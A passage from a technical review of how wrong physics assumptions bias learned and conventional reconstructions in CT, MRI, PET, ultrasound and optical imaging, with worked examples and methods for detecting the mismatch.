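Wrong assumptions about noise can also hurt a method on real scans. DDS, described earlier, treats every measurement as equally noisy. In CT, however, the variance of a log reading is roughly e^g/I₀, where g is the total absorption along the ray and I₀ is the number of photons sent. A ray that loses 99 percent of its photons therefore has 50 times the variance of one that loses half. Shi and colleagues simulated data with either uniform Gaussian noise or photon noise, at levels that gave filtered backprojection similar scores. DDS recovered fine detail with the Gaussian noise but did much worse with the photon noise, because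 it assumes equal variance.

The case study used raw projections from patients, with diffusion models trained on other patients' images. The brightness scales did not match because the calibration factors were unavailable, so the team used the brightness of bone and background in one pair of images to estimate a conversion. With 40 angles, DPS scored 29.10 decibels and SIRT 23.11, whereas SIRT had scored higher on the rocks at 60 projections. The team describes these reconstructions as approximate, but a developer who had tested DPS only on the rocks would have rejected a method that did well on patient data.

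### Did the trained network learn the instrument's defects?

SwinIR scored 4.35 decibels higher than the best diffusion method at 60 projections, possibly because it had learned to correct image defects caused by the scanner. It was trained to turn sparse-view reconstructions into full-view ones. The team made the full-view images using the median of ten calibration frames of each type, and removed rings caused by faulty detector elements. The test projections had only a randomly chosen calibration frame and no ring correction. SwinIR could have learned to correct these defects if its training inputs also contained them. The diffusion models learned only from the full-view images, so they had no examples of the defects.

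The other scores fit this explanation. SIRT, DDS, Reddiff and two total-variation methods all scored between 27.7 and 28.5 decibels, whether they had 60 projections or 200, so missing views can't have been their main limitation. Random noise in the reference can't have been the main limitation either, because SwinIR reached 33.75 decibels against the same reference. The main limitation was probably something systematic that a network can learn.

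SwinIR may have learned the sharpness and texture that filtered backprojection gives the reference images, or a difference in brightness scale, rather than a defect in the scanner. Being trained to minimise error also gave it the usual advantage in PSNR.

The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both rocks were scanned on the same instrument, and Shi and colleagues state that their benchmark assumes an accurate forward model. The rotation centre moved by one pixel between the two scans, but the team recorded a separate value for each. They did not test what would happen if the software used the wrong value.

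A better test would be to train SwinIR twice on the first rock, once with measured sparse projections and once with projections simulated from the full-view image. Both versions would then reconstruct the second rock from measurements taken at the original synchrotron and at a different one. If training on measurements helped only at the original synchrotron, the network would probably have learned that instrument's defects.

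### When the sound speed is wrong

*Deep learning in photoacoustic tomography* (Hauptmann and Cox, 2020) explains that software usually ignores variations in sound speed within soft tissue because they are often small and rarely known in advance.

*Eleven Primitives and Three Gates* (2026) tested the effect of assuming the wrong speed of sound on real ultrasound data, using a conventional method with no learned prior. The data came from 75 flat sound waves sent at different angles. For each pixel, the software calculates when each wave's echo should arrive and adds the echoes together. If the assumed speed is wrong, echoes that should reinforce each other partly cancel. PSNR fell from 33.1 dB with an error of 10 m/s to 24.9 dB at 200 m/s. Fat would cause an error of about 90 m/s, so the largest errors tested are more than most soft tissue would produce.

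Some of that fall comes from displacement, since raising the assumed speed of sound by 200 m/s moves an echo from a depth of 40 mm to 45.2 mm. The true structure of the tissue was unknown, so the scores measure only how much each image differs from the one made at 1,540 m/s. If 1,540 m/s was wrong, a more accurate image could get a lower score.

Ultrasound tomography maps the speed of sound instead of assuming it. The conventional method adjusts the map until simulated waves match the recorded ones, which is slow. Networks trained on simulated waves can produce a map in milliseconds, but they have trouble with real scans. *DA-UCT* (2026), which concerns muscle and bone, attributes this to differences between simulated and real data in both the speed maps and the waveforms. A failure on a real limb could therefore come from distribution shift, if the limb's speed map is unlike those in training,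 or from physics mismatch, if the simulator gets the waveforms wrong.

Photoacoustic imaging has produced a more encouraging result on human data. In *Learning a Filtered Backprojection Reconstruction Method for Photoacoustic Computed Tomography*, Chen, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a network to filter the recorded sound before a fixed backprojection step. They trained it only on 4,500 noise-free simulated breasts, then applied it without retraining to real scans of both breasts of a healthy volunteer. The real probe had 96 detectors, each 1.1 mm wide, whereas the simulation assumed 107 point detectors. The images had fewer artefacts and false connections than those from standard filtered backprojection, and were close to those from an iterative method that took about 1,000 times as long.

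Chen and colleagues attribute this success to the scanner's geometry. Detectors spread over a hemisphere around the breast record enough sound to determine the image uniquely and stably, so the network needs to fill in little missing information from its training images. In simulation, the network also worked on mice, which look very different from breasts. But a stable reconstruction can still be biased if the assumed physics is wrong, as in the two-coil example.

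The test on the volunteer could not reveal such a bias. The team subjectively chose sound speeds of 1,509.15 m/s for the left breast and 1,503 m/s for the right. The iterative reference used the same recordings and speeds, so a wrong speed would distort the reference image and the image being tested in much the same way.

Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy hardly changed across sound speeds from 1,447 to 1,555 m/s, with an SSIM of 0.997. The backprojection step probably used the correct speed each time, because an error of 60 m/s would misplace a source 85 mm from a detector by 3.4 mm, or about seven pixels, and lower the scores. The test therefore suggests that the learned filter works at any known speed in that range, but it doesn't show whether the method tolerates an incorrect speed.

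Other teams have trained on measured data. In *Physics-driven deep learning photoacoustic tomography*, Shen, Niu and colleagues (2024) scanned ten fingers, in which bone reflects and bends the sound. They made the training targets from the whole ring of detectors, after discarding the part of each recording that bone had contaminated. The network learned to produce similar images from full-length recordings by only part of the ring. They report that this reduced the artefacts from bone, but they tested it on a single finger, using the same scanner. The ten fingers belonged to five volunteers, so the same person may have supplied both the test finger and a training finger.

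*Towards robust quantitative photoacoustic tomography via learned iterative methods* (2025) reports that its networks could reconstruct experimental data after retraining. A retrained network built around a physics-based iteration reproduced the features of a test object more accurately than a U-Net. The researchers had so few real samples that they needed to add simulated ones, and they describe accurately simulating the recorded sound as an unsolved problem.

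These studies on measured data lack an independent reference. Researchers can make one for simple phantoms, but this is not feasible in living tissue. The data behind *PhotIQA*, a collection of photoacoustic images with quality ratings, include absorption values that a separate optical instrument measured on an extra batch of each phantom's material. Synthetic data avoid the problem because the true image is known, but they cannot contain errors that the simulator leaves out. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* (Chen, Park and colleagues, October 2026) relies on synthetic data.

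### Misplaced detectors and scattered light

Diffuse optical tomography sends light into tissue and measures what reaches detectors elsewhere on the surface. Almost every photon scatters many times, so the forward model is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each source–detector pair to each point in the tissue. Errors in the assumed positions of the sources or detectors make this matrix wrong.

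Zhao, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Unrolled-DOT*, tested whether training could correct this error. They placed an electronic-ink display behind a block that scatters light about as strongly as tissue. The display could show thousands of known images, so they were able to record 5,000 real measurements of handwritten digits and use 4,500 of them for training. Each layer of their network computes

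x_{k+1} = h(Sx_k + Wy)

where h sets small values to zero. With the usual physics, W is ηAᵀ and S is I − ηAᵀA. Most unrolled networks keep A fixed, but here training could change both W and S, so the network could learn a new forward model.

The team started the network with a matrix for the wrong source and detector positions. After 2,000 training iterations, the matrix's most sensitive regions had moved to the correct positions. The mean squared error fell from 5.6 to 0.020, and the correlation with the true images rose from 0.29 to 0.88.

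The fall in squared error exaggerates the benefit. If the true images have values from 0 to 1, a blank image would have an error of at most 1, so an error of 5.6 mostly reflects the wrong brightness scale. The correlation is more informative because it does not depend on scale. But training also adjusted the rest of the network, and the experiment did not include a network that started from the correct detector positions. The experiment shows that training can recover from misplaced detectors, but not how much of the improvement came from correcting their positions.

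Real training data may have mattered more than the built-in physics. With all 625 source–detector pairs, a one-layer version of the network reached an SSIM of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the better of two conventional solvers. Zhao and colleagues found that AUTOMAP, which learns the whole mapping from data to image, was slower but produced images of comparable quality after training on the same measurements. All the measurements came from one instrument and one block, so a network trained on them might need retraining after any change to the setup.

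Training on simulated data leaves errors in the simulator uncorrected. In *DEEP-squared*, Wijethilake, Anandakumar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to remove the blur that scattering causes in microscope images of living mouse brains. The microscope illuminates the tissue with 32 patterns in turn, and the network combines the resulting images into one sharp image. Paired training images from live mice were impractical to collect, so the team simulated them with a detailed model of the optics, the camera noise and the scattering. The network has no data-consistency step, so the assumed physics affects the result only through the training data.

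In simulation, Wijethilake and colleagues' network worked down to a depth of six scattering lengths. A scattering length is the average distance light travels between scattering events, which they took to be 50 micrometres. In live mice, the network worked at four scattering lengths, or about 200 micrometres, but failed at six. The researchers infer that their forward model no longer matches the microscope at greater depths, but they did not confirm this with a controlled experiment.

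A small error in the scattering length could have this effect, because the share of light that escapes without scattering falls exponentially with depth. If the true scattering length were 45 micrometres instead of 50, the unscattered light from a depth of 100 micrometres would be about 20 percent weaker than the model predicts, and the light from 300 micrometres would be about 49 percent weaker. Noise is another possible cause, since very little light returns from that depth.

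The team had better evidence at shallower depths. They imaged fluorescent beads through a scattering liquid four to five scattering lengths thick, then removed the liquid to obtain a reference. The network recovered beads as small as 1 micrometre across. The mouse images had no such reference, and Wijethilake and colleagues say they cannot yet rule out false structures in them.

In simulation, a network trained at a depth of exactly two scattering lengths gradually got worse as the true depth moved away from two, over a range from 1.6 to 2.4. Training on a mixture of depths reduced this loss. That should help when the scattering length is uncertain, but not with errors that the simulator never produces.

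Simulated images were also of little use for choosing a network. The team compared five combinations of network design and training loss and found no significant differences between them on simulated images, but one combination handled the mismatch better than the others on real images.

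## What happens to measurements and automated analysis made from the images?

A wrong forward model can bias a measurement made from an image by tens of percent while the image looks normal. Doctors and researchers use many such measurements, including the relaxation time of brain tissue and the tracer uptake of a lung nodule. An error that varies smoothly across the body causes no visible streaks or ghosts, and in some measurements the wrong value fits the data exactly.

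### A wrong T1 with no residual

T1 is the time constant with which a tissue's magnetization recovers after a radio pulse disturbs it. One fast way to measure it is to take several images with different flip angles, the angles by which the pulses tip the magnetization. Olsson, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing bias in dual flip angle T1-mapping in human brain at 7T*, give the signal for small angles and rapid pulses as

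S(α) = A α (TR/T1) / (α²/2 + TR/T1)

where α is the flip angle in radians, TR is the time between pulses and A is an amplitude that depends partly on the amount of water in the tissue. The radio field that tips the magnetization, called the transmit field, is uneven, so the true angle at a given place is bα. Putting bα into the equation and dividing the top and bottom by b² gives

S = (bA) α (TR/(b²T1)) / (α²/2 + TR/(b²T1))

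This is the original equation with A replaced by bA and T1 by b²T1, so software that assumes the nominal angles will report those two values.

Suppose that b is 0.9, the true T1 is 1000 ms, A is 100 and TR is 18 ms.

| Nominal angle | True angle | Measured signal | Predicted with T1 = 810 ms, A = 90 | Predicted with T1 = 1000 ms, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 3.6° | 5.66 | 5.66 | 6.15 |
| 10° | 9.0° | 9.32 | 9.32 | 9.45 |
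| 16° | 14.4° | 9.12 | 9.12 | 8.82 |

Every measurement fits the wrong values and not the true ones. Adding images at other small angles would not help, because the substitution works for any α. With the exact signal equation, the fit is not perfect, but the misfit at these angles is less than 0.1 percent of the signal.

Real transmit fields can be much further off than this. In one brain at 7 tesla, Olsson and colleagues looked at areas where b was 0.73 and 1.23, which would make a T1 of 1,000 ms read as 533 ms in the first and 1,513 ms in the second. At 3 tesla, *Quantitative Parametric Mapping of Tissues Properties from Standard Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2021) describes a 20 percent difference as typical and reports a resulting T1 error of 44 percent, as b² predicts. Other ways of measuring T1 are less sensitive to flip angle errors. *T1-mapping in the heart* estimates that the flip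 angle varies by 25 percent across the heart at 1.5 tesla. But in MOLLI, a method that inverts the magnetization and measures its recovery, the resulting error from the readout pulses is only a couple of percent.

### Why a network inherits the error

A network can learn T1 mapping without reference maps. It estimates T1 and A for each pixel, the signal equation turns them into predicted images, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real images. In the example above, the network's loss (the sum of squared differences) is zero at 810 ms and about 0.35 at the correct 1000 ms. Training therefore penalizes the correct T1, and adding more scans with the same flaw makes the network's estimates more consistent but not more accurate.

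A network trained on simulated pairs of signals and T1 values also returns b²T1 for real signals if the simulator uses nominal angles, because it learns to invert the wrong equation. A network trained on real scans with accurate reference T1 maps could be more accurate, because it might learn the typical pattern of the transmit field in a head.

The usual remedy is to measure b with a separate scan. The software can then use bα in the signal equation, or divide the finished T1 map by b² and the amplitude map by b. For a network, the corrected angle has to go into the training loss or the simulator. Dividing the network's T1 output by b² afterwards is exact only if the network has learned the equation exactly, without shifting unusual values towards typical ones.

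The correction depends on an accurate map of b, because an error of 1 percent in b causes an error of about 2 percent in T1. *Analysis of the Precision of Variable Flip Angle T1 Mapping* (Lee, Callaghan and Nagy, 2017) shows how noise in the map adds to the noise in T1. The map can also be biased. *The effect of and correction for through-slice dephasing* describes how variation in the main field through a slice can distort the results of one common method of measuring b.

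Even a perfect map of b would leave other errors. Olsson and colleagues kept the flip angles fixed and changed only the length of the radio pulses. The most common T1 in white matter rose from 1,128 ms with 2,000-microsecond pulses to 1,373 ms with 210-microsecond pulses. Shorter pulses have to be stronger, and strong pulses disturb hydrogen bound to large molecules, which lowers the signal from water. This is called magnetization transfer. The signal equation leaves it out, so the lower signal produces a longer T1 estimate.

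### Maps from ordinary hospital scans

Most hospital MRI scans do not measure T1 directly, but their brightness depends on it. In *Quantitative mapping from conventional MRI using self-supervised physics-guided deep learning* (2026), van Lune, Mandija and colleagues trained a network to infer T1, T2 (the time constant of signal decay) and water content from three standard brain images. They used 4,121 scan sessions from four Philips scanner models at one hospital. Their signal equations use the nominal flip angles.

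The average values for white and grey matter varied by about 1 percent or less between scanner models and between groups of scan settings. However, all these scans used the same types of pulse sequence, so an effect missing from the equations could bias them all in a similar way. When van Lune and colleagues trained a version on several sequence types and scanned one volunteer with three different protocols, the T1, T2 and water maps looked inconsistent by eye, though they give no figure for the disagreement. They think the likely causes are effects that the equations omit, including the uneven transmit field and magnetization transfer.

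Another of their tests shows that reproducible maps can be badly wrong. The network is normally limited in how it can rescale the brightness of the predicted images. Without that limit, the average difference in T1 between two scans of the volunteer fell from 6.9 to 0.7 percent, but the T1 values became too high to be physically plausible.

In a later paper, *Retrospective macromolecular pool fraction mapping from conventional clinical MRI*, van Lune, Fuderer and colleagues (2026) add magnetization transfer to the equations and estimate the share of hydrogen bound to large molecules, which falls when nerve fibres lose their insulating myelin. They trained and tested the network on 7,705 sessions from Philips and Siemens scanners. Two protocols in one healthy volunteer gave values that differed by 7.7 percent on average. In 70 sessions from patients with demyelinating disease, the estimated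 share was 35.6 percent lower in lesions than in normal-looking white matter.

The fall in lesions agrees with earlier studies that used dedicated scans, but this agreement does not show that 35.6 percent is correct. The signal equations contain four tissue properties and the network receives only three images, so the missing information must come from fixed assumptions or learned patterns. The paper has no paired reference scans to check these against. The equations also take the flip angle and radio power from the scan protocol, although both vary across the head.

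### MR fingerprinting

MR fingerprinting varies the flip angle over hundreds of pulses and compares the signal in each pixel with a computed dictionary of signals for different tissues. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-calibrated B1+ and B0 Field Inhomogeneities Estimation (SAFE)*, found that ignoring the uneven transmit field biased T2 by 21.5 percent in one region of the brain. The bias in T1 was smaller, because most of the information about T1 comes from the period after an initial pulse that is insensitive to the transmit field. Changes in T2 and flip angle can produce nearly the same signal, so fitting both at once gave poor results.

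Gao and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate the flip-angle error from the ratio of two images in the same scan. One image has a nominal flip angle of 8°, where the signal is almost proportional to b, and the other has an angle of 75°, where the signal depends on b much less. On test scans, the estimated field maps were within 3 percent of maps from a separate calibration scan. In 86 patients, T2 values corrected with the network's maps were almost identical to those corrected with the calibration scan. Without correction, T2 tended to be too low in deep regions such as the putamen and hippocampus, where the true flip angle is usually higher than the nominal one. The comparison shows that the network can replace the 16-second calibration scan, but it does not test the corrected T2 values against an independent measurement.

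Test objects, called phantoms, can provide an independent measurement. *MRpro* compared T2 values from a fast sequence with those from a slower standard one in a phantom. The average difference was 12 ms when the software assumed a constant transmit field and 5 ms when it used a more complete signal model.

Bias in an AI-accelerated scan does not always come from the AI. *Cross-Scanner Harmonization of AI/DL Accelerated Quantitative Bi-Parametric Prostate MRI* measured T2 errors as large as −37 ms in a phantom with reference values from 70 to 170 ms. The errors varied with the type of pulse sequence and were similar on a second scanner with different reconstruction software, so the paper attributes them to the sequence.

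### Diffusion MRI and the noise floor

Diffusion MRI weakens the signal according to how freely water moves, and researchers fit a tissue model to the pattern of signal loss. Scanners usually save only the magnitude of the signal, which cannot be negative, so noise raises its average. This matters most at the strongest diffusion weighting, where very little signal is left. The average magnitude is 1.55σ when the true signal equals the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and 5.1σ when the true signal is 5σ. Denoising reduces the scatter but leaves the average too high.

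In *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation*, Karat, Jallais and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a learned method ignores this offset. They used 100,000 simulated signals to train a set of 200 decision trees to estimate how much of the signal came from thin cylinders, which represent nerve fibres. When the training signals contained ordinary noise with an average of zero, the estimates were accurate at a high signal-to-noise ratio but increasingly biased as the ratio fell. Adding the magnitude offset to the training signals removed most of the bias. A small neural network performed almost identically, so the choice of learning method mattered much less than the simulated noise.

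Karat and colleagues call this a covariate shift, a form of distribution shift. Here the shift arises because the simulator omits a step that the scanner performs, so it is also a physics mismatch.

The correction requires a good estimate of the noise. Errors of 10 or 20 percent in the assumed noise level brought back a bias, which was worse when the signal was weak. If the noise estimate was too low, the fibre fraction came out too high. The paper's discussion gives the opposite direction, but its definition of the error supports this one. The bias is likely in practice because the standard noise estimator in the study consistently gave values that were too low. When the noise estimate was wrong, conventional fitting had a smaller average bias than the learned method, but its results were more scattered.

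The effect also appeared in real brain data. On a single scan with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8.8, the estimator trained on zero-average noise seemed to overestimate the fibre fraction in white matter and showed less contrast between white and grey matter. Averaging four scans reduced the differences between estimators. No one knows the true fibre fractions in that brain, and the simulated tests used the same tissue model for training and testing. The study therefore measures the effect of wrong noise assumptions, but not of a wrong tissue model.

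### Tracer uptake with the wrong attenuation map

In PET, doctors often use the standardized uptake value (SUV), the tracer concentration in a lesion adjusted for injected dose and patient weight. The SUV depends directly on the attenuation map, so it can be wrong if the CT scan does not line up with the PET scan.

Pan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Improving data-driven gated (DDG) PET and CT registration in thoracic lesions*, measured the effect in 30 patients with 51 lesions. They reconstructed each PET scan three times, changing only the attenuation map. The first map came from the original, misaligned CT, the second from the same CT after a neural network had warped it to match the PET data, and the third from an extra CT scan matched to the same part of the breathing cycle.

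On average, the highest SUV in a lesion was 34.4 percent higher with the matched CT than with the original CT, and 18.1 percent higher with the warped CT. One lung nodule 0.9 cm wide had an SUV of 1.87 with the original CT, 2.08 with the warped CT and 4.21 with the matched CT. Only the last is above 2.5, the study's threshold for high uptake. Pan and colleagues chose patients who had a misaligned lesion, so these figures do not show how often such errors occur.

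The network also put some structures in the wrong place. It moved one lymph node into a rib, where the node could be mistaken for cancer that had spread to the bone. The node's SUV was 9.19 with the warped CT and 8.79 with the matched one, so the mistake was hard to detect from the uptake value. The network was trained on random shifts, rotations and stretches of existing scans rather than on real breathing, which may explain why it moved ribs that the matched CT left in place.

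Other networks replace the CT scan. *CT-Less Attenuation Correction Using Multiview Ensemble Conditional Diffusion Model* (2025) generated an artificial CT from uncorrected PET images. In a study of 159 head scans, the average error in regional PET values was 1.48 percent. For whole-body scans, *Anatomical and Physical Supervision for CT-less PET Attenuation Correction* (2026) reports an average organ bias of 2.70 percent on a challenge's validation set.

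An average over an organ can hide an error in a small lesion, so *GPDM* (2025) compared uptake in individual lesions for four networks that correct the PET image directly. Two of them had larger and more variable errors, especially in bone lesions. For the best network, the fitted line for soft-tissue lesions was y = 1.049x − 0.268, where x is the SUV with CT-based correction. The line gives 10.2 for a lesion with an SUV of 10, but 2.35 for one with an SUV of 2.5. All three papers use CT-based correction as the reference, so a network that reproduced the errors of a misaligned CT would score better than one that avoided them.

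### Segmentation, detection and diagnosis

Segmentation software outlines an organ or tumour so that a computer can measure it. If the image is distorted, the outline can match it perfectly and still give the wrong size. For example, if a gradient error stretches an MRI scan by 2 percent in every direction, a tumour's measured volume rises by about 6 percent. Comparing the software's outline with ones that experts drew on the same stretched image would not reveal the error.

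In heart scans, software often outlines the heart on the CT image and then measures tracer uptake inside that outline on the PET image. *Deep Learning-Based CT-Less Cardiac Segmentation of PET Images* reports that the two images are very frequently misaligned, and suggests heartbeat and breathing as one reason. When this happens, part of the heart muscle lies outside the outline, and the software measures the wrong tissue.

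Misalignment can also change a diagnosis. *Hybrid cardiovascular imaging*, a consensus statement from two European medical associations, warns that a misaligned CT can create an apparent defect in the heart's blood supply or hide a real one. It describes a 44-year-old man with shortness of breath whose false-positive scan became normal after software realigned the images. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment produced false defects in 40 percent of cardiac PET/CT scans. In their own study, a 0.5 cm-wide lung lesion was identified only with the matched CT, although its SUV was already 6.59 with the original CT.

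The evidence for MRI reconstruction is less direct. The studies that found the false groove in a brain image and the poorly visible knee tear did not isolate an error in the forward model as the cause.

Good detection results do not rule out such an error either. *Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) tested a denoising network on PET scans of 258 patients, using half the usual data. Readers found 99.9 percent of the lesions visible in the full-data images, with one false positive, and the highest SUV in each lesion was 1.01 percent lower on average. This is direct evidence about detection, but the study compared two versions of the same scan, so an error in the attenuation map that affected both would cancel out.

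These studies found errors in uptake values and, in a few cases, lesions or heart defects that appeared or disappeared when the physics changed. They provide no evidence on treatment, complications or survival. A doctor might plausibly leave a nodule with an SUV of 1.87 alone and investigate the same nodule at 4.21, but Pan and colleagues compared images and did not follow the patients. Doctors also consider a nodule's size, its growth and the patient's history.

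## Can a mismatch be detected?

A mismatch can sometimes be detected from the scan alone, but only if the scan has more readings than the image needs and the error changes those readings in a way that no image could. Many of the errors described so far fail the second condition. A wrong flip angle gave a T1 of 810 ms that fitted every measurement, and a fully sampled MRI scan with distorted gradients still fits the plain Fourier model exactly. Detecting errors like these requires outside information, such as a reference image.

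### The size and pattern of the residual

The quickest check is the size of the residual, which takes one more run of the forward model to compute. Suppose a scan has m readings and n unknown pixels, with m larger than n, and the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ. If the assumed physics is right, the squared residual of a least-squares image averages (m − n)σ². A much larger value means that no image fits the data under the assumed physics.

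The two-coil example had two readings and two unknowns, so its residual was zero and the ghost of 6.7 left no trace. Suppose the scanner has a third coil with a sensitivity of 0.8 to both pixels. Only the left pixel contains signal, so this coil reads 80, and the software has to solve

a + 0.5b = 100

0.5a + b = 55

0.8a + 0.8b = 80

No pair of values satisfies all three equations. Least squares gives a = 96.1 and b = 6.1, with residuals of 0.9, 0.9 and −1.7, whose root sum of squares is 2.1. The faulty coil map changed the data by 5, so less than half of the error appears in the residual. The rest is in the image, where the ghost is nearly as bright as before.

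Whether a residual of 2.1 stands out depends on the noise. The table is based on an alarm that goes off in 5 percent of scans where the assumed physics is correct.

| Noise in each reading | Chance that the alarm catches the faulty map |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 7% |

The third coil reliably reveals the error only if the noise is well below 2.1. At a noise level of 5, an incorrect map is hardly more likely to set off the alarm than a correct one.

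A real image has many pixels, and the pattern of their residuals is more informative than their size. Suppose 100 pairs of pixels have the same brightness and the same map error, with noise of 5. The average squared residual rises by only 18 percent, which an 8 percent underestimate of the noise would also produce. But the map error shifts the residuals in the same directions in every pair. Averaging the signed residuals across pairs reduces the noise to 0.5 and leaves the shift of 2.1 unchanged, more than four standard deviations from zero. Software can therefore look for residuals that repeat across neighbouring pixels, coils or scans.

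Extra coils do not expose every error. If the true sensitivities to the left pixel were 1.025, 0.55 and 0.84 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the coils would read 102.5, 55 and 84. An image of (100, 5) would fit all three readings exactly, so the ghost would again leave no residual.

Undersampling eliminates the spare readings. Four coils at fourfold undersampling provide roughly one reading per pixel, as in the two-coil example. With a single coil, some image fits any undersampled k-space data exactly, regardless of how the scanner behaved.

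The residual is also harder to interpret in a grey-box method, because the learned prior pulls the image away from the best fit. A developer therefore cannot use the (m − n)σ² rule and has to set the threshold for flagging a mismatch from scans where the assumed physics is known to match the scanner.

### Hiding part of the data

A flexible method can fit the readings it receives and still predict others badly. To test for this, the software can hide some k-space samples or one coil's data, reconstruct the image from the rest, and measure how far the image's predictions are from the hidden readings. Each hidden set requires another reconstruction from less data.

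In the three-coil example, hiding the third coil's reading gives the image (96.7, 6.7) again, which predicts a reading of 82.7 instead of the actual 80. This prediction error of 2.7 is larger than the residual of 2.1, but its noise is larger by the same factor. Hiding data therefore does not make a mismatch easier to detect when least squares has only one spare reading. It is more useful for a network that can fit its input too closely.

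A model can predict hidden k-space points badly even when its assumed physics is correct. In a single-coil MRI scan, the measured points do not determine the hidden ones, so the prediction comes entirely from the prior. With several coils, the coil maps link the points, so a wrong map can spoil the prediction.

Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, avoid hiding whole samples. They split one measurement y into two noisier copies:

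y⁺ = y + cw

y⁻ = y − w/c, where c = √(α/(1 − α))

The term w is fresh random noise with the same statistics as the scanner's, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how the information is split between the two copies. With Gaussian noise, the errors in the two copies are independent. At α = 0.5, each copy has about 1.4 times the original noise. The software draws possible images from y⁻ and scores how well they predict y⁺. Sprunck and colleagues point out that testing the images on the same data that produced them would be too optimistic, because the images already tend to agree with those data.

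In 13 of 15 measurements, a test based on the score correctly identified which of five similar blurs had degraded the photograph. When the test combined three photographs, it identified all five blurs correctly. Two versions of an older method based on residuals were right in 6 and 7 of the 15 single-photograph cases. The new test needed 1,000 sampled images for every candidate blur, 100 for each of 10 splits.

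This is good evidence that one noisy measurement can reveal a wrong operator, but the task was easier than detecting an unknown scanner fault. The correct blur was always on the list, and the noise level was known. The two copies also contain the same physics error, since splitting changes only the noise. An image that fits y⁻ under the wrong physics may therefore predict y⁺ well. The test probably works for blur because fitting the data with a wrong blur usually requires an odd-looking image, which the prior makes unlikely.

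### Consistency between CT projections

CT projections must be consistent with one another, and software can check this before it makes an image. If the rays are parallel and the whole body is in the beam, the log readings from each angle should add up to the same number, which is the total absorption of the slice. The centre of mass of the projection should also follow a sine wave as the scanner turns. These are the simplest of the Helgason–Ludwig conditions, which the projections of any object must satisfy.

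Beam hardening can break the first rule. In a 10 by 20 cm block of the two-energy material from the earlier example, rays along the length cross 20 cm and each give a log signal of 4.67, which adds up to 46.7 over the 10 cm width. Rays across the width cross 10 cm and each give 2.57, which adds up to 51.4 over the 20 cm length. The totals differ by about 10 percent, far more than the noise in a sum over hundreds of detector elements.

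The projections of a round cylinder of the same material satisfy every consistency condition. They are identical from all sides, so their totals agree, and under the simple physics a cylinder that is less dense in the middle would produce them exactly. This apparent drop in density is the cupping artefact.

A detector shifted sideways by δ breaks the second rule. Over a full turn, the centre of mass is off by δ at every angle, which no shift in the object's position can explain. Over a half turn, a shift of 1.27δ in the image accounts for most of the error and leaves a typical disagreement of 0.44δ. The error is therefore harder to detect in half-turn scans, where it also shifts the anatomy in the image.

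Scatter and motion during the rotation can also disturb the totals. The check takes very little computation, but it fails if an arm extends outside the beam. Hospital scanners use fan- or cone-shaped beams, so the software must either sort the rays into parallel sets first or use a version of the rules for that geometry.

### Re-simulating the measurements

Another check uses the reconstructed image to simulate a second scan. In Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction*, this cyclic measurement consistency works as follows:

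1. The network reconstructs an image from the measured k-space lines.
2. The software simulates a new scan of that image, with the undersampling pattern moved by one line and a little noise added.
3. The network reconstructs a second image from the simulated data.
4. The software compares both images with the original measurements.

The residuals of the first and second images, each divided by the size of the data, are ζ₁ and ζ₂. The test flags a mismatch when ζ₂ − ζ₁ exceeds a threshold. Each simulated pattern requires one more reconstruction, and fourfold undersampling allows three shifted patterns.

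The method is meant to catch networks that reproduce the measured lines but get the missing ones badly wrong, as happens under a small adversarial perturbation. On 75 knee slices, such attacks reduced an unrolled network's PSNR to 16.16 decibels. Saberi and colleagues expect ζ₁ to stay small under attack, but the simulated scan samples some of the corrupted lines, so the second reconstruction no longer matches the data. In their tests on knee and brain scans, ζ₂ − ζ₁ clearly separated attacked scans from clean ones, although each dataset needed its own threshold. They report distributions of the statistic rather than detection rates.

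The test can miss a wrong coil map, because the simulated scan uses the same map. In the two-coil example, the image (96.7, 6.7) produces simulated readings of 100 and 55, which reconstruct to (96.7, 6.7) again. Both residuals are zero, so the test does not detect the ghost. If least squares has enough data for a unique image, re-simulation without noise always returns the same image, so ζ₂ equals ζ₁ however wrong the physics is. A learned network could still fail the test if the mismatch made it unstable, but Saberi and colleagues did not test wrong coil maps or field errors. They simulated 25 small spikes in k-space, a fault that electrical interference can cause, but they chose the strengths to do the most damage and tested repair rather than detection.

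### Why repeated reconstructions can agree on a wrong answer

Diffusion methods can produce many different images from one scan. Webber and Reader (2024), in *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction*, list this as an advantage because the variation between the images can measure uncertainty at each voxel (3D pixel). This measure assumes that the operator, the model of the scanner's physics, is correct, so it doesn't include uncertainty caused by a mismatch.

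The simplest case shows why. If A is linear and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian, the covariance of the possible images is

(AᵀA/σ² + C⁻¹)⁻¹

where C is the covariance of the prior. The data y do not appear in this formula. The uncertainty map is therefore identical whether the scanner followed the assumed physics or not.

In the two-coil example with noise of 1 and a nearly flat prior, 95 percent of the sampled values for the right pixel lie between 3.7 and 9.6, although the true value is zero. Reducing the noise to 0.1 narrows the range to 6.4–7.0, so a less noisy scan makes the ghost look more certain. With the lesion prior from the earlier example, about 99 percent of samples would contain the false lesion.

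Training several networks and comparing their images has the same weakness if all of them use the same coil map. Disagreement is still a useful warning, but agreement is little evidence that the operator is correct. A developer could change the operator between runs to expose some of the uncertainty about it, but this covers only the errors that the developer thought to include. In the two-coil case, using 0.55 instead of 0.5 for the faulty sensitivity changes the right pixel from 6.7 to 0.

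The spread of the samples can be wrong even when the physics is correct. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* reports that common approximations make some samplers settle too early on one type of image, so the samples can contain the wrong proportion of each type. If 20 percent of the samples contain a lesion, the probability of a lesion is not necessarily 20 percent.

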